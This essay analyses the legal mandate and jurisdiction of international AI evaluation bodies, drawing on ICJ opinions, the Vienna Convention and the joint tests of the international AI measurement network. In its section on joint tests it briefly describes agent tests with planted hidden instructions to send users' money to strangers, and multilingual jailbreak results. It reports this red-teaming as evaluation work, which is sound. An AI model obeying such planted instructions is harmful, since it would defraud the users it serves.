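# Jurisdictional Limits of Multilateral AI Evaluation and Safety Bodies

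## What gives an international testing body its authority

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These institutes have begun to do some of this work jointly, and since at least 2023 company leaders and scholars have proposed an international agency that could verify what developers and states do with such systems. Any such body starts from a mandate, the tasks and powers its founders set out when they created it. AI systems change faster than founding texts. Sooner or later someone will ask the body to test a type of system that its mandate does not mention, or to act on a model from a country that never joined. Whether it may do so depends mostly on rules much older than AI, which international courts developed in cases about a river commission, the United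 Nations and the World Health Organization.

### Kinds of body and kinds of act

A national institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is an office of one government. It takes its powers from that country's law, and where the law gives it no right of access to unreleased models, it tests them with the developers' permission. A network of institutes links several such offices, which agree to compare methods or run tests together; the network may have no property or staff of its own. The main example in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). A regional regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, applies legislation that a group of states made through common institutions, and enforces it with the threat of fines. A treaty organization has a founding treaty, member states, and its own staff and budget. AI has no such organization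 yet, but many proposals take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The actions these bodies take also vary in weight, and testing is the lightest. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and test it without permission. If a model stays on the developer's servers, outside testers see only what the public interface shows unless the developer grants more access, for instance before release. Publishing the results carries more weight because a developer can lose customers over a bad result and attackers can get ideas from a detailed one. A recommendation, such as that a developer delay a release until it has fixed a weakness, adds the body's judgement about what someone else should do. The heaviest action is a restrictive measure, which limits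 the training, release, use or sale of a system.

A testing body needs little legal power to test models, publish results and make recommendations, at least where it already has access. Restricting a model requires a rule that binds the developer and an authority that can enforce it. But if a government requires a model to pass a test before it can be sold, the testers are helping to restrict the model even if their mandate doesn't mention restriction.

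### Powers given and powers implied

An international organization has only the powers its member states gave it, whereas states have a general competence to act that nobody needs to grant. Lawyers call the organization's powers attributed powers, and they call an act beyond them *ultra vires*. It is hard to decide which powers the founders gave when the founding text doesn't address the question, and three advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, supply most of the answer. Advisory opinions respond to legal questions from UN organs or agencies. They are not binding in themselves, but governments and courts treat these three as leading statements of the law.

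In 1948 attackers killed or injured several people on UN missions, including the mediator Folke Bernadotte, whom gunmen shot in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could itself bring an international claim against a responsible state, both for the damage to the organization and for the harm to the victim. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the Court answered yes to both, unanimously on the first and by eleven votes to four on the second.

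The Charter, the UN's founding treaty, did not expressly settle the matter, so the International Court of Justice reasoned from the UN's purposes. Its members had given it organs, special tasks and the capacity to make agreements with them, which made sense only if the UN could hold rights and duties in its own name. Nor could the UN do its work if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together every time it had a grievance. The Court added that this did not make the UN a state or a "super-State". A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, whereas those of an organization depend on its purposes and functions, as specified or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice.

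The claim on the victim's behalf was harder to justify. The Court relied on the doctrine of implied powers, under which an organization has the powers that follow "by necessary implication" from its founding text because they are essential to its duties. The UN sends agents into dangerous places. An agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might not act independently of it, and some agents have no nationality or no government willing to help. The Court therefore concluded that the UN's duties implied a power to bring claims for its agents.

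Judge Green Hackworth dissented on this point. In his view, implied powers must derive from powers the founders expressly granted, because general purposes are too loose a source. The disagreement would matter for an AI agency, since a lawyer could derive almost any power from a purpose such as reducing the risks of AI. An express power to test models would support fewer implied powers, perhaps to store model weights securely or hire contractors. The majority's approach prevailed, but under its wording, implied powers must be essential, and a power that is merely useful does not obviously qualify.

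The 1949 opinion also held that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create a legal person that non-members had to recognise. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, an editorial comment on the opinion, pointed out that this went beyond the Charter's articles and allowed claims against any government. But the judges assumed that the non-member had already broken a duty it owed, and asked only whether the UN could bring the claim. They did not hold that fifty states could impose new duties on non-members. An AI agency with almost universal membership might therefore expect non-members to recognise its existence, but could not expect them to open their data centres for inspection.

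In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice considered whether UN members had to pay for peacekeeping forces. The UN had sent one force to the Middle East after the Suez crisis of 1956 and another to the Congo in 1960, and several members, including the Soviet Union, refused to pay. One argument against paying was that peacekeeping belonged to the Security Council, while the General Assembly had set up the Middle East force. The Assembly asked the Court whether the spending counted as "expenses of the Organization", which members must bear under Article 17 of the Charter. The Court held that it did, by nine votes to five according to its own summary.

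The judges started with the text, which used "expenses" without a limiting word such as "regular" or "administrative", and with the practice of the Assembly, which had provided for unforeseen spending on peace and security every year since 1947. Under their test, spending on something outside the UN's purposes could not be an expense of the UN. But if the organization could plausibly maintain that an action was appropriate for one of its stated purposes, the action was presumed to be within its powers. If the wrong organ had acted, that was an internal irregularity, and the organization might still owe the money. The Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to give the Court final authority to interpret the Charter, so each organ had to determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least".

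This is a generous standard, but the Court relied heavily on consent. The Middle East force entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's agreement, and the Court stressed that only the Security Council could order coercive action. The case gives good support to an AI body that wants to run a new kind of test with the host state's agreement, but very little to one that wants to impose a test without it. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* criticizes the Court for deciding only whether the sums were expenses and leaving aside what each member owed. The Soviet Union and France still withheld payment after the Court's opinion, and in 1965 the United States gave up its attempt to strip them of their votes.

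The third opinion went against the organization. In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, given the health and environmental effects. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court voted eleven to three not to answer. A UN agency may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The Court found that the question was legal, whatever the political motives behind it, but that it fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities.

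The last of the twenty-two functions listed in the WHO's constitution is to take all necessary action towards its objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples. The Court accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for their use. But the injuries and the doctors' work would be the same whether or not the attack was lawful, so the Court found that legality had no sufficient connection with the WHO's functions. The assembly had already argued that no health service can cope with a nuclear war, that prevention is the only remedy, and that prevention requires clarity about the law. The Court answered that the WHO could take only those preventive steps that fell within its listed functions.

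The Court based this on what it called the "principle of speciality". States create an organization to promote certain common interests, and those interests limit its powers. Within the UN system, the use of force and disarmament belonged to the UN itself. If an agency could claim authority over a weapon just by showing that it affected the agency's objectives, every agency could claim almost every subject. The World Health Assembly's vote did not change this, because a majority vote cannot give an organization a power it lacks, even when it follows the correct procedure. On the same day, the Court did give an opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons in response to a separate question from the General Assembly, which, unlike the WHO, had the authority to ask.

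The Court was more accommodating in 1962 than in 1996 partly because the UN has broader purposes than the WHO. The UN exists to keep the peace, among other large aims, while the WHO deals with health. An AI testing body would probably resemble the WHO, since its subject would be technical and other organizations already deal with weapons, trade and privacy. On the 1996 reasoning, a body set up to measure what models can do could test a model that selects military targets and publish its error rate, but it could not declare the use of that model unlawful, however high the error rate. Another difference is that in 1996 the Court had to establish its own jurisdiction, so it could not leave the WHO to judge its own powers. Most acts of most organizations never reach a court, and in practice the 1962 presumption applies to those acts.

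### How to read a mandate

Courts interpret a founding treaty by the same rules as other treaties. States codified those rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. Article 31 requires the interpreter to read the words in good faith and in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Later practice also counts if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the drafting records and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty, either to confirm a reading or to settle the meaning when Article 31 leaves it obscure or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. For founding treaties, the International Court of Justice added that the nature of the organization, its objectives, what it needs to work effectively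 and its own practice may deserve special attention.

Suppose a treaty empowers an agency to "evaluate general-purpose AI models for risks to public safety", and a member asks it to test a model that only designs proteins. The request fits the treaty's purpose, since a protein designer might help someone make a toxin, but it conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose". Purpose helps in choosing among meanings that the words can carry, and these words can hardly carry the wider one. If the agency had tested several such models over the years, and every member had taken part without objecting, that record would be evidence that the members had agreed on a wider reading. The drafting records might still support the narrower reading, for instance if delegates had proposed including biological design tools and had voted the proposal down.

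If the request instead concerned an autonomous agent that combines three general-purpose models with some ordinary software, the text would be much easier to apply. The agency would be testing listed systems in a new arrangement, and a risk that appears only in the combination is still a risk to public safety.

Practice is the element most open to abuse, because a majority can produce it by acting. In 1962 Judge Percy Spender wrote separately that an organ's habit of exceeding its powers could not be a guide to what those powers are, especially when a minority of members had opposed it. The 1996 opinion is consistent with that view. The WHO's earlier reports dealt with the health effects of nuclear weapons, not their legality, and a single resolution adopted over opposition could not show that members agreed on a new reading. A government that dislikes an extension should therefore object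 early and on the record, since silence counts as agreement in some circumstances. Members who want a new power can amend the treaty, which is slow but not unusual. WHO members amended their constitution five times between 1960 and 1994.

### Outsiders, and agreements that are not treaties

Under the third-state rule in Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. Article 35 adds that such a state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty among sixty states on AI inspections thus cannot require a sixty-first to admit an inspector. The main exception is customary law, which can bind outsiders to a treaty's rule if states generally come to follow that rule out of a sense of legal duty. No rule on AI testing is near that point.

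Even among members, such a treaty would normally bind only governments, and would reach a developer through the law of the state where it is based. That state must perform the treaty in good faith, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it from using its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If its parliament has never given inspectors the right to enter a laboratory, the state is in breach, but the developer can still refuse them entry.

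Under the third-state rule, a treaty cannot impose duties on a non-party without its consent, but members may still set conditions for selling AI services in their own markets, within their trade commitments. A non-party whose companies cannot meet those conditions loses business even though it has broken no obligation. Joint bodies exert much of their pressure on outsiders this way, and lawyers disagree about when such pressure becomes, in effect, an obligation.

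Many joint arrangements on AI are not treaties. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention* covers only agreements "governed by international law", and governments often prefer a joint statement outside that definition because it needs no ratification and they can rewrite it at the next meeting. The Network rests on a non-binding arrangement of this type, so the rules on powers and interpretation barely apply to it. Breaking a political commitment is not a legal breach. The Network is not a separate legal person, so it cannot have implied powers, and an *ultra vires* act is hard to define. Its members can agree to test a new category of system, and any member that thinks a test goes too far can stay away.

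Each participant in such an arrangement is still limited by its own national law. An institute that joins a shared test needs a basis in that law for handling a company's secrets or passing results abroad. The group as a whole can change course easily because it cannot require anything of anyone.

### Making rules for conduct abroad and enforcing them

Without a treaty, a government that wants to regulate a foreign developer has to rely on its own jurisdiction. International lawyers divide this into jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the authority to make rules for people or conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce, which is the authority to compel compliance through inspection, seizure or penalties.

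The standard starting point is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and convicted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey could not prosecute him without a rule permitting it. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court held that states had wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad unless a rule prohibited it, and that France had shown no such rule. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore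 there.

States later reversed the result for ship collisions by treaty, and many lawyers now doubt that the freedom to prescribe was ever that wide. They look for a real link between the state and the conduct, such as territory, nationality or a threat to essential security. Nobody seriously disputes the rule on enforcement.

States sometimes claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct because of its effects at home, but this basis is much contested. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, a US appeals court applied American antitrust law to agreements that foreign companies had made abroad, on the ground that the companies meant to affect imports into the United States and had done so. Other governments resented this effects doctrine, and Britain passed a law in 1980 to obstruct such claims. The EU's highest court nevertheless accepted a version of it in the *Intel* competition case in 2017, for conduct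 whose effects in the Union are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. These limits matter for AI because people nearly everywhere can reach a model on the internet, so it has some effect nearly everywhere. If any effect were enough, every state could regulate every developer.

A state that may lawfully require a safety test for a model trained abroad can fine the company's local subsidiary or keep the product off its market, but it cannot send officials to a foreign data centre to copy the weights. An international body is more constrained because it has no territory of its own. Its inspectors can enter a country only if that country has agreed, either in a treaty or for a particular visit. Open-weight models are an exception, since the body can download a copy and test it without sending inspectors.

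### The Security Council

The fifteen-member UN Security Council can create duties for a state over that state's objection, because all UN members agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. Once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order economic measures under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under other treaties. In a 1962 opinion, the International Court of Justice described the Council as the only organ that can require enforcement by coercive action against an aggressor.

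A government must comply with a Council resolution even if it has no seat on the Council or votes against the resolution. This obligation still rests largely on consent, because each of the 193 member states accepted the procedure when it joined the Charter, agreeing in advance to decisions whose content it could not know.

The UN Security Council has used its binding powers to set general rules as well as to respond to particular crises. Resolution 1373 of 2001 required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, and Resolution 1540 of 2004 required laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Critics objected that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the world. The Council could in principle also find that some use of AI threatens international peace, and then order states to admit inspectors. This would need nine votes and no veto from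 China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so their own governments could veto an order to inspect them. The power would therefore be easiest to use against states where little advanced AI is developed.

### Why consent may not be enough

A body can act lawfully and still give the people it affects no good reason to accept what it does. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) address this problem by distinguishing two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense, which is their subject, if it actually has that right. Such an institution may make rules and penalize people who break them, and people within its domain have a reason to comply, or at least not to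 interfere, whether or not they like a particular rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even one that seems pointless.

Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set a standard lower than full justice. Governments disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only institutions that met its own ideal, few institutions would have support. They also argue that progress towards justice needs working institutions, so waiting for perfect ones would be self-defeating.

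Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an institution is legitimate simply because states created it by consent and through the proper procedure. Many governments do not represent their people, and some systematically violate their rights. It is hard to see how the signature of such a government could give its citizens a reason to obey. Weak states may also have no real option of refusing. The notes to *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* cite Richard Steinberg's study of the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, in which poor countries' consent to new rules was merely nominal because their alternatives were so unattractive. Buchanan and Keohane also think it unrealistic to hold international institutions to the democratic standards that apply to states.

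*The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (Karlsson Schaffer, 2010) summarises and then criticises Buchanan and Keohane's three-part standard for legitimacy. An institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states. It should also meet three substantive criteria: it does not violate basic human rights, it brings benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals. Finally, it should have what Buchanan and Keohane call epistemic virtues, which means giving outsiders the information to judge its performance and letting them contest and revise its goals. In their view, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the substantive criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them.

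Outside scrutiny is probably the most demanding requirement for a body that produces test results. The article compares an institution that resists examination to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. An AI testing body has honest reasons for secrecy, since a published test of bioweapons knowledge is partly a study guide, and developers will not hand over trade secrets that may leak. It could still let independent experts inspect the tests under confidentiality and publish how it chose those experts, so that the public would not have to rely on its word alone.

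Even if state consent is not sufficient for legitimacy, it may be necessary. The case against this is that requiring unanimous consent gives a veto to the state whose conduct endangers the others. A government that shelters a reckless developer would have to approve the developer's inspection. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the refusal of a government that does not answer to its own people also has little moral weight. A serious reply is that powerful states tend to decide what counts as a danger, and the right to refuse may be a weak state's only protection. An inspection without consent also has to rest on force or economic pressure, which only some states can apply.

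The reply seems strong enough to make consent the normal requirement, but not an absolute one. A body that acts without an affected state's consent must meet the other criteria more fully. The risk to people outside that state must be grave, the measure must be no heavier than the risk calls for, and the affected state and the developer must have a real chance to answer the evidence. If China refuses to join an AI treaty, the third-state rule prevents the treaty from imposing any duty on China, but the refusal has little bearing on legitimacy under a standard that counts the consent of democracies. A joint body might therefore have a good claim to legitimacy without China and still be unable to inspect many of the systems it was set up to watch.

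### Power, reach and acceptance

Any attempt to extend a joint body's tests or restrictions to something its founders did not name raises three separate questions.

1. Does the body have the power to do this kind of act? The evidence is the founding text, anything that follows from it by necessary implication, and practice that the members have accepted. A power to test does not by itself include a power to restrict.
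2. Does the power reach this target? A body may have every right to inspect and still have no right to inspect this model, this use or this country, because the definition stops short of it or the home state never consented.
3. Do those affected have reason to accept its use? They include the developer, the home state and people elsewhere who would bear the risk or lose the service, and their reasons can differ.

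## The international network of AI evaluation institutes

The Network has no founding treaty, so its mandate has to come from two short texts from 2024, a few later statements, and what its members have done together since. They have tested models jointly three times, so there is some practice to compare with the texts and statements.

### The founding texts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" to speed up the science of AI safety. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK Government published, lists steps they might take towards common methods, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building tests and data sets together. They did not promise to do any of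 this, since the statement introduces the activities with "may include" and qualifies some of them with "as appropriate".

The summit's main declaration, published by the Australian Government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has slightly broader wording. In it, governments supported safety institutes and other institutions "including supervisory bodies", and undertook to promote networks between them. That phrase is weak support for having the Network supervise developers, because governments called for the network in the statement of intent, which refers to institutions that do research, run tests or write guidance.

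Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but did not become members of the network. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States announced in September 2024 that Kenya, which had not signed, would be the last member to join at that stage.

The ten members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They are the institutes or government offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself "a forum that brings together technical expertise" and set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. On testing, the members aim to work towards common best practices, which "may include conducting joint testing exercises".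 The four priorities do not include monitoring incidents, which governments had listed in Seoul.

The members qualified all of this with the words "in line with our mandates", so each institute's powers under its own law limit what it can do in the Network. Neither founding text gives the Network a right of access to any model, obliges a member to join a test, or sets a voting rule. The members described their institutes as organisations that "suggest solutions" to the risks of advanced AI, which would cover general advice on safeguards. Telling a company to delay a particular release would go well beyond that, and neither text provides a basis for restrictive measures.

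### Later statements

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK Government, in its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that the UK would become Network Coordinator. The release did not withdraw the mission statement, and testing whether a model helps with fraud still counts as measurement. But a member that wants the Network to judge how much risk is acceptable will now find it harder to persuade the others, who can object that the Network's name and stated focus concern measurement.

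The members also want different things from the Network. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's participation is aimed at technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants the Network to build trust in AI so that more people adopt it. Both governments can support better measurement without agreeing on its purpose.

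In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and some open questions, which UK AISI set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The points concern good method. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their choices well enough for others to repeat the work, and report uncertainty. One open question is how to test whole AI systems, meaning a model together with its tools and surrounding software. Members agreed that evaluators should test systems as well as models alone, so extending the Network's reach to systems would have their support, but they had not settled on a method.

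The members issued their first best-practice guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026. As UK AISI explained in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best, and keep logs. The Network has no authority over these evaluators, so the guidance works only if they choose to follow it or someone else requires them to. A parliament could do that by requiring developers to pass tests that follow the guidance. The parliament's authority would then make the rule binding, even though ten institutes had written part of it.

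If the Network went further and recommended that a named company withdraw a model, no court would have jurisdiction over the Network as such. A member could object, refuse to put its name to the recommendation, or leave. A member's government could also order its own institute to stop, which would be easy in Britain. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that ministers set up the British institute without legislation and changed its mandate twice in fifteen months. The company might sue an institute in that institute's national courts, but it could not sue the Network, which is not a legal person. Neither founding text provides a procedure for people who relied on the model.

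### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on three public benchmarks. One contained school mathematics problems, another tested reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and the third compared performance in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged in its pilot report that models already scored close to the maximum on the first two benchmarks. This did not matter much, because the institutes wanted to learn whether they could run the same test and get the same results.

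At first, the teams' mathematics scores differed by more than five percentage points. When they compared code and logs, they found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different lengths of output. Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent once it fixed this. In the reading test, the Americans scored the same model almost ten points higher than the British did, largely because the Americans had worked harder on the instructions they gave it. A regulator that made a pass mark a condition of sale would need to settle such details in advance, since the same model could otherwise pass in one country and fail in another.

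In their second test, in February 2025, the members moved from testing general ability to testing safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes two strands. Singapore and Japan led the first, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 (27B) from Google. The institutes gave the models requests in ten languages, in categories such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

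*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of this strand. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Most results came from a single run with few human reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

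In the second strand, the UK tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, including about 130,000 attempts at a benchmark that France had built. The members warned readers not to take either strand as a sign that a system was unsafe or fit for release. The warning kept the exercise within a mandate to improve methods, and a developer would have found it hard to object when the members had disclaimed any verdict on its product.

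The third test, which the members published in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI summarised it in *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so failures caused no real harm. The agents passed about 40 per cent of the time in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. The two models that acted as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about a quarter of cases.

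In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tasks on two more models and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt led to almost no extra successes. However, the agents encountered faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the test may have understated their abilities. That possibility makes it harder for any body to certify a model as safe on the grounds that it failed a dangerous task.

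### How the members chose the models

The three institutes in the pilot said they chose Llama because it was an open model suited to a proof of concept, and gave no other reason. For the second test, Vij and colleagues wanted two models so that they could compare patterns and include some variety in design and approaches to refusal. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose the agents in the fraud strand because they differed in size and access, one having closed weights and the other open, and because both could already use tools. None of these reasons concerns a suspected danger, a complaint or a model's country of origin.

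All the models the members named came from companies in the United States or France, both Network members. The members also chose models with published weights, which they could test without the developer's permission. The third test included a closed-weight model, which would have required at least a customer's access, but the members did not name it. In the second test, they named the models but did not disclose which scores belonged to which model. The record contains no known case of a developer resisting a test.

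Keeping products anonymous is reasonable if the aim is to improve methods, and it probably makes cooperation easier. But a bank choosing an agent learns only that one unnamed product fails more often than another. If the Network began to publish scores under company names, its power to test would be the same, but companies could lose customers because of the results. Developers would then have good reason to demand a chance to check and dispute them, and the founding texts provide no procedure for doing so.

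The tests expanded the Network's work without any change to its founding texts. Within nine months, the members went from testing models on school mathematics to testing agents that might commit fraud. Legally, this was a modest extension, because the mission statement refers to "advanced AI systems", which plainly include agents, and the members who took part had agreed to do so.

It is less clear how much those members could decide. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to code each member's role in each test. They found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. The reports do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any test. Adan and colleagues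 caution that the reports may omit some of a member's work and do not show whether members chose their roles.

The division of work mattered for the results. In the third test, the automated graders disagreed with people most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the Network, so India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, had no official part in the test. An Indian user could reasonably ask why a foreign institute's finding about safeguards in Hindi should count as authoritative. A better method would help, as would including an Indian institute when the members decide what counts as harm.

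### Did the United States leave joint testing?

The US institute helped to lead the Network's first joint test and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis in the second, but it is not listed among the nine participants in the third. Adan and colleagues found no later joint test published by October 2026. The published record therefore shows the US institute absent from only one test, which is narrower than Rost's claim in April 2026 that the Network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments".

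The United States also remained in the Network. NIST reported that CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego and would keep taking part in the discussions, and UK AISI still listed the country as a member in July 2026. None of these accounts mentions a formal withdrawal from testing. The United States probably had no commitment to withdraw from, since the mission statement provides only that the members' work "may include" joint tests. It is best described as a member that took a smaller part in the second test and did not take part in the third.

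In June 2025, a month before the third test appeared, the US Secretary of Commerce directed CAISI to work on security guidelines and voluntary standards for industry. A shift in priorities might explain the US absence, but so might staffing or the choice of subject. Whatever the reason, the absence shows the limits of the Network's authority, because the country where several of the leading developers are based could skip a test without breaking any rule. The other nine could also proceed without its approval.

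### Why the members' powers do not add up

Together, the network's ten institutes have more languages, staff and computing power than any one of them. But acting together gives them no new legal powers, such as a right to inspect laboratories, because an agreement between institutes does not change the law of any country.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, provides the best evidence on what powers these bodies have. It covers nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union. None has a frontier developer, as the paper measures it by estimated training compute, but all have some influence over how people use and regulate AI. The team aimed for regional spread but was limited to languages its members could read. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, it read the original texts of laws,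 guidance and strategies, looking for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, arrangements for testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and duties to report serious incidents. It recorded a provision as absent only after a set search found nothing.

Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they identified were in binding law, and that nearly all the evaluation bodies they mapped can test and report but have no authority to act on the results. No jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty to evaluate on model developers. The sample includes nine of the Network's ten members. The tenth is the United States, where NIST describes CAISI's work with industry as developing voluntary standards.

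The mapping omits defence and national-security instruments, many of which are unpublished, so it would not show a security ministry's powers over AI. It also omits voluntary commitments by companies, which provide much of the actual access to models. But the Network could not rely much on secret powers or voluntary access, because the government or company could withhold them from the other members.

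The EU's AI Office is the exception in the network because it can demand information from developers and fine them. The EU legislature gave it those powers to apply EU law, and it cannot transfer them to Singapore or Kenya. In the third joint test, the Office was one technical contributor among several, and its participation did not make the joint mandate regulatory. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the Office's contribution as "deep technical expertise".

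A joint finding can still have legal effects through a member that has legal powers. If the Network found that an agent leaked passwords, the AI Office could use the finding as grounds to open its own inquiry, gather evidence under EU law and give the developer a hearing. The EU would impose any penalty. The developer would need access to the joint test's methods to defend itself, which is another reason to keep good records. An institute without such powers could only pass the finding to its government and hope that an existing law applied.

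Access to unreleased models is also hard to share. A developer that lets the British institute test a model before release, probably under terms of confidentiality, has not agreed to let nine other governments see it. The developer's home state may also want a say, as the 2026 dispute over British access to American models showed. A common right of access for the Network would have to come from its members' domestic law. Their legislatures would have to pass matching laws, or their governments would have to conclude a treaty and implement it domestically.

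### A role for the Network in the Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. They committed to a common framework for testing the most capable models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared repository. They also recognised "the role that existing networks", including the Network by name, "can play" in making methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

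Only four of the Network's ten members come from countries that signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union did not sign. The other five signatories, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, have no institute in the Network. Finland and the Netherlands belong to the EU, but the EU's member is an office of the Commission, which did not sign.

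One can argue that the declaration changes the Network's mandate. The mandate is political, so governments can revise it with another political text, and no founding document prescribes an amendment procedure. The heads of government who signed in Paris outrank the institute directors who launched the Network in San Francisco. The members also changed its name and focus at an ordinary meeting in 2025. As coordinator, the British institute can put the Paris tasks on the agenda. If the other members carry them out without protest, they would find it hard to claim later that they had never agreed.

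The opposing argument is that recognising a role a network "can play" expresses a hope and gives no instruction. More importantly, four of the Network's members cannot speak for all ten. Even a majority vote in a treaty organization cannot create a power that the founders withheld, and it would be strange if a minority could do more in a body based only on its members' agreement. Five of the signatory governments and all nine companies are outside the Network and cannot assign it work. The 2025 change is a poor precedent because the Network's own members made it at their own meeting.

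The second argument is stronger, but it rules out less than it might seem to. Making methods comparable and sharing them across regions already fall under the testing and inclusion priorities of 2024, so the Network can do both, as the signatories hoped, without a new mandate. The common framework for managing risks and the shared repository are more difficult. If Britain proposed that the Network run the repository and publish results under company names, this would depart from the Network's practice of concealing which model earned which score. The six absent members would have to agree, or at least take part knowingly over some time.

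The companies' signatures help institutes get access to models more than they help with the mandate. Anthropic and OpenAI signed although their home government did not, and the developers that signed agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This gives a British or French institute another argument when it asks to test their models, but leaves the terms largely to the companies. Of the three developers whose models the Network has named, only Mistral signed.

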